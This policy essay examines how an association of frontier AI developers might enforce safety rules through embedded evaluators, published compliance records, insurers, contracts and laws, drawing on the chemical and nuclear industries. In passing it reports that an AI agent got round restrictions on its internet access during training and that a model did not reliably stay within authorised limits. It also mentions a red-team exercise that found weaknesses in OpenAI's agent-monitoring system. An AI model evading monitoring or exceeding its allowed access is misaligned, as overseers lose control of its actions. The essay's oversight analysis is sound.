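In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi sets out OpenAI's terms and welcomes the work, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. The assessors may discover a dangerous model, but his most important point for an association is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

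Limits on whom an assessor can talk to also make breaches harder to find. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that refusal.

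Employees may be too afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues feared that the company would search their phones. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but evaluators who rely on staff to point out problems will learn less if staff believe the researchers' account.

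Outside evaluators can find serious problems even with limited access. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But evaluators also need enough time. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

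### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The company under review usually chooses its evaluator, and sometimes pays it. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But its first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates.

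Control over publication is another way to influence an evaluator. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post (METR, 2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had wanted strict editorial control but softened its position between 5 and 8 October, a week before it announced METR's access. Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic's quick change shows that these terms are negotiable, at least when the public is watching.

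An association could negotiate the terms of outside evaluations once for all its members. Members would pay into a common fund, and the association's independent staff would assign an evaluator to each company and decide when to replace it. A standard contract would guarantee the evaluator's right to publish whether a member had complied and would let any employee speak to the evaluator in private.

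This would be harder because the companies want to protect their secrets. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would prevent people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An association could then use a separate team for each developer, as long as all the teams applied the same criteria and a senior reviewer outside the companies compared their verdicts.

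### Published records, contracts, insurers and customers

Publishing each member's compliance record costs little and can damage the reputation of companies that break the rules. The association should publish the same facts for every member, such as missed deadlines, failed checks and uncorrected problems, so readers can compare the records. Someone outside the company also has to verify these facts.

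Anthropic's risk reports show how useful an outside verdict can be. In its February 2026 report, the company drew a conclusion about how much risk its models posed by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR found that a survey of staff who used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would probably not have noticed these weaknesses. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report.

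A developer can still release a model after a bad review. The review affects the company only if customers, investors, employees or officials act on it.

Members could agree to penalties by contract. The association would need a precise rule, an arbitrator whom no member controls, and money it can collect without a long lawsuit. But US courts generally refuse to enforce a contract payment meant to punish rather than compensate, and the association loses very little when a member skips a test, so a member could challenge a $600 million penalty clause. Smaller payments tied to real costs, such as the price of a repeat test and an investigation, would be easier to defend but would not deter the breach in the illustration.

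The association could also suspend a member's access to some shared information or require the member to pay for an independent monitor. It should never withhold an urgent warning as a punishment, because that would put the member's users at risk.

Insurers can enforce rules by charging more to companies that break them, or by refusing to cover them. This works only if developers need the insurance and the insurer can estimate the risk. Thomas doubts that insurers could handle an AI catastrophe. The entire pool of private insurers for US nuclear plants offers policies of only $500 million, while a single commercial aircraft is insured for $750 million to $2 billion. A developer that would go bankrupt after a disaster also has little reason to buy insurance for losses beyond its assets.

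Cyber insurance suggests a more modest role for insurers. According to Thomas, they failed for decades to reduce their customers' cyber risk and then succeeded mainly by insisting on established practices, such as prompt software updates and a second proof of identity at login. An insurer could similarly require AI developers to seal off test environments and keep complete logs, which might have prevented or shortened some of the 2026 breaches. It would be much less able to judge whether a model had crossed a biological threshold.

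Cloud providers and large customers can impose bigger losses on a developer than any association can. If a developer has annual sales of $60 billion, losing customers who account for 1% of those sales would reduce its revenue by $600 million a year, although the lost profit would be smaller. To use this power, a hospital or bank would need a contract that let it leave if the developer lost its certificate, and another supplier to switch to. The association would also need to be able to withdraw the certificate quickly.

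Cloud providers are less neutral than hospitals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computing power and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Each also develops models, so it might have to punish a competitor or a company it has invested in. Each would have to decide alone whether to refuse to host a developer, because a joint refusal would look like a boycott. Government agencies have fewer such conflicts and could require the association's tests in their purchasing terms.

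### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US chemical industry feared strict new laws. Its trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours, and made participation a condition of membership. In its early years, the programme did not require outside audits and had no explicit penalties for members that failed to follow the codes.

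In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used government data on toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

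Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. A company could benefit from the programme's good name whether or not it followed the codes, so the programme attracted companies that needed a better reputation. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

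Earlier researchers could not assign companies to the programme at random, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not show. Later research used statistical methods designed to address this problem and had more mixed results. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study of accidents found that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69%, or roughly three accidents per 100 plants a year.

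One possible explanation is that a company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, and the public notices. Pollution mostly harms other people and attracts less attention. If this is right, AI developers will follow rules against embarrassing failures, such as an agent breaking into a stranger's system, more faithfully than rules about hidden choices, such as how carefully they test an unreleased model. The association should therefore focus its audits on the hidden choices.

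### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant, watches people work, and grades the plant from one (best) to five.

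INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the chief executives of all the member companies when they meet. The industry's mutual insurer also uses them to set premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can close a plant, reinforces both of these pressures.

Peer reviewers identified problems early at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but the company's leaders did not have to act until the plant stopped earning money. According to Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the institute criticised the plant's management for years without much success. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh assessment, and the top executives soon left.

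Reactor safety improved greatly in the following decades. INPO's president, James Ellis, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and usually none by 2009. Researchers can't isolate INPO's contribution from these figures because every operator joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and because federal regulation and the operators' experience changed over the same period.

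Several of the conditions that helped INPO are missing in AI:

| Condition | US nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Few enough for chief executives to know one another | Even fewer |
| Shared reputation | An accident at one plant threatened all of them | A serious incident leads to investigations of the whole industry |
| Competition | Most sold power in separate regions when INPO began | They sell similar products to the same customers |
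| Regulator | Can close any plant | No US agency licenses models |
| Insurance | The law requires it, and the insurer uses INPO's grades | Nothing comparable |
| Coverage | Every operator | Some developers stay outside or work abroad |
| What inspectors check | Plants that change slowly | Models and methods that change within months |

The first two conditions apply well to AI developers. After the Hugging Face attack, officials and journalists examined every large developer, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved. Peer pressure could work among a dozen chief executives who see one another's results.

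The biggest difference between the two industries is competition. A nuclear engineer could show a visiting colleague how a plant worked without losing customers to the colleague's employer. AI developers have more to hide from one another, so independent evaluators would have to do most of what INPO's visiting engineers did. Export controls on Claude Fable 5 showed that the US government can take a model off the market, but the government had no established standard for doing so. INPO members knew that poor operations could lead to a shutdown, whereas AI developers can't yet tell which breach, if any, would get a model withdrawn.

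### How AI developers have treated their promises

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company abandoning a rule it supported. Its policy used to commit it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Anthropic would now consider delaying a model only in narrower circumstances, which depend partly on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors.

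Anthropic blamed rivals that were racing ahead for its decision to rewrite its promise. A member that expects others to defect reasons this way, and an association with credible checks could ease that concern. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the original promise. Outsiders cannot rely much on a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep. Thomas adds that OpenAI, which faced the same pressure, cut the time it spent on safety testing before release.

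Companies did accept some costly delays later in 2026. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until the 28th, in addition to its two-week pause in part of Astra's training. Anthropic halted its external cyber tests and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

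These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition always outweighs safety. However, each one followed an incident or a worrying result in the company's own models, and each company decided for itself when to restart. Some pauses also protected the company from another public failure. They are weak evidence of whether a developer would wait 30 days under an association's rule when its model seemed fine and a rival was about to launch.

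On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a more formal promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to strengthen internal controls, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty, and the companies took more than two months to agree on a deadline for hiring auditors.

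The accord's vague wording makes it easy to keep. Its signatories promised to work with an evaluator without specifying how much the evaluator could see. OpenAI can therefore plausibly say, in a statement quoted by ITPro, that its four assessments also support its commitments under the accord, even though the programme falls well short of the access Altman had promised two weeks before the accord. An association that adopted the accord as its rule could report full compliance while the evaluators knew very little. It should instead specify the minimum access, the questions every auditor must answer and the date of the public report.

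### When the law can punish a breach

State officials have begun to use general laws against AI companies that allegedly break their safety promises. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and counts the attack among 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified.

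Bonta also argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he is suing over, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins on this point, a developer that publicly promises to follow an association's rules could be sued for ignoring them, even if the association has no power to fine it. But having to give up profits deters a company only if it is almost certain to be caught, and the threat of lawsuits may lead companies to make vaguer promises.

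A developer can also make a commitment to a public official. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that state attorneys general secured commitments from OpenAI on safety and security decisions when the company restructured. It argues that OpenAI's controlling non-profit must now account for its handling of the Hugging Face incident. Members of an association could make similar commitments to follow its minimum rules, and an attorney general could then sue a member that broke its commitment.

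State AI laws offer a more regular way to enforce the rules, because they require developers to publish a safety framework. An association could require each member to copy the association's rules into that framework. In California, a member that broke one of those rules would then also violate state law, which requires developers to follow their frameworks. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly matter to the developer in the illustration, but a public finding by the state could cost a company far more in lost contracts.

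From 2028, an Illinois law called SB 315 will require annual audits. The auditor assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. If the framework includes the association's 30-day rule, the auditor will have to look for evidence that the company waited 30 days. The law would also cover developers outside the association, but the auditor would check only what they had promised. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass easily.

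A federal proposal would address this weakness. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations", and frontier developers would have to hire one for regular audits. The auditors would also judge whether a company's measures were adequate to deal with catastrophic risks, and recommend changes if they were not.

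| | Who must have an audit | What the auditor checks | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies that signed | Largely left to each company | No penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, from 2028 | Whether the company follows its own framework | Depends on enforcement by the state |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Frontier developers | Compliance, and whether the measures are adequate | Recommendations, with no power in the draft to force changes |

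Trahan's office told Transformer that the final bill would require companies to do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. That would give auditors a lot of power, so companies would need a way to appeal and CAISI would need to remove careless or biased auditors. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI.

An association could write detailed tests for the licensed auditors to use and update the tests as models change. The statute would make the audits compulsory, and CAISI could reject tests that were too lenient. Auditors would still have to judge for themselves what is adequate, or members could pass by writing weak rules for one another.

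The draft would also override state laws on developing AI models, for three years. If Congress kept the override but weakened the audits, it could remove Illinois's check without providing a good replacement. House Democrats signalled strong opposition to the June draft, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

Thomas describes another approach, known as private governance, in which companies that join a government-certified body receive protection from some lawsuits. If one member's safety failure causes the body to lose its certification, every member loses that protection, so members have a strong financial reason to watch one another. But they might hide a member's breach to save the certification, so the government would need its own source of information. Thomas also points out that peer pressure works poorly in a body with only a few members.

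### Companies, countries and models outside the association

Members will find it hard to keep an expensive rule if an outsider can ignore it and take their customers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta prefers each company to take responsibility for its own products. However, it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord, so a company may accept light commitments and stay out of a body with stricter ones.

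An association can send non-members urgent warnings, publish its methods and let them take its tests for a fee, without sharing all its confidential information. Customers could then ask any developer for its test results, whether or not it had joined. These measures would not make a determined non-member delay releasing a model, but compulsory audits could at least subject it to the same checks as members if it did business where the law applied.

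Some foreign developers disagree with the basic idea of restricting access. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu, believes that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. A US association can't audit such a company without its consent, but it could test the company's public models and report the results to customers and governments. A shared channel for warning about urgent dangers, such as a jailbreak that also works on Chinese models, would be easier to agree on than a common release rule.

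Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can suspend the copies people have downloaded. A fine can discourage future releases but can't undo this one. Any rule for open-weight models therefore has to apply before publication. Testers should also remove the model's safeguards and measure what the altered model can do, because an attacker could do the same.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The estimate covers two models and one kind of skill, so the gap in biology could be different. If it holds for cyber, a 30-day delay uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the leading developers' advantage, unless they keep working on the next model while they wait. This makes members more reluctant to accept repeated delays, especially if they fear losing customers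 to a foreign rival in the meantime.

The same estimate suggests that trusted access may give defenders a head start of only four to seven months before attackers can download a similar model. An association could help defenders use that time by requiring members to give software maintainers early access, and by tracking how many serious flaws the maintainers fix before a comparable open-weight model appears.
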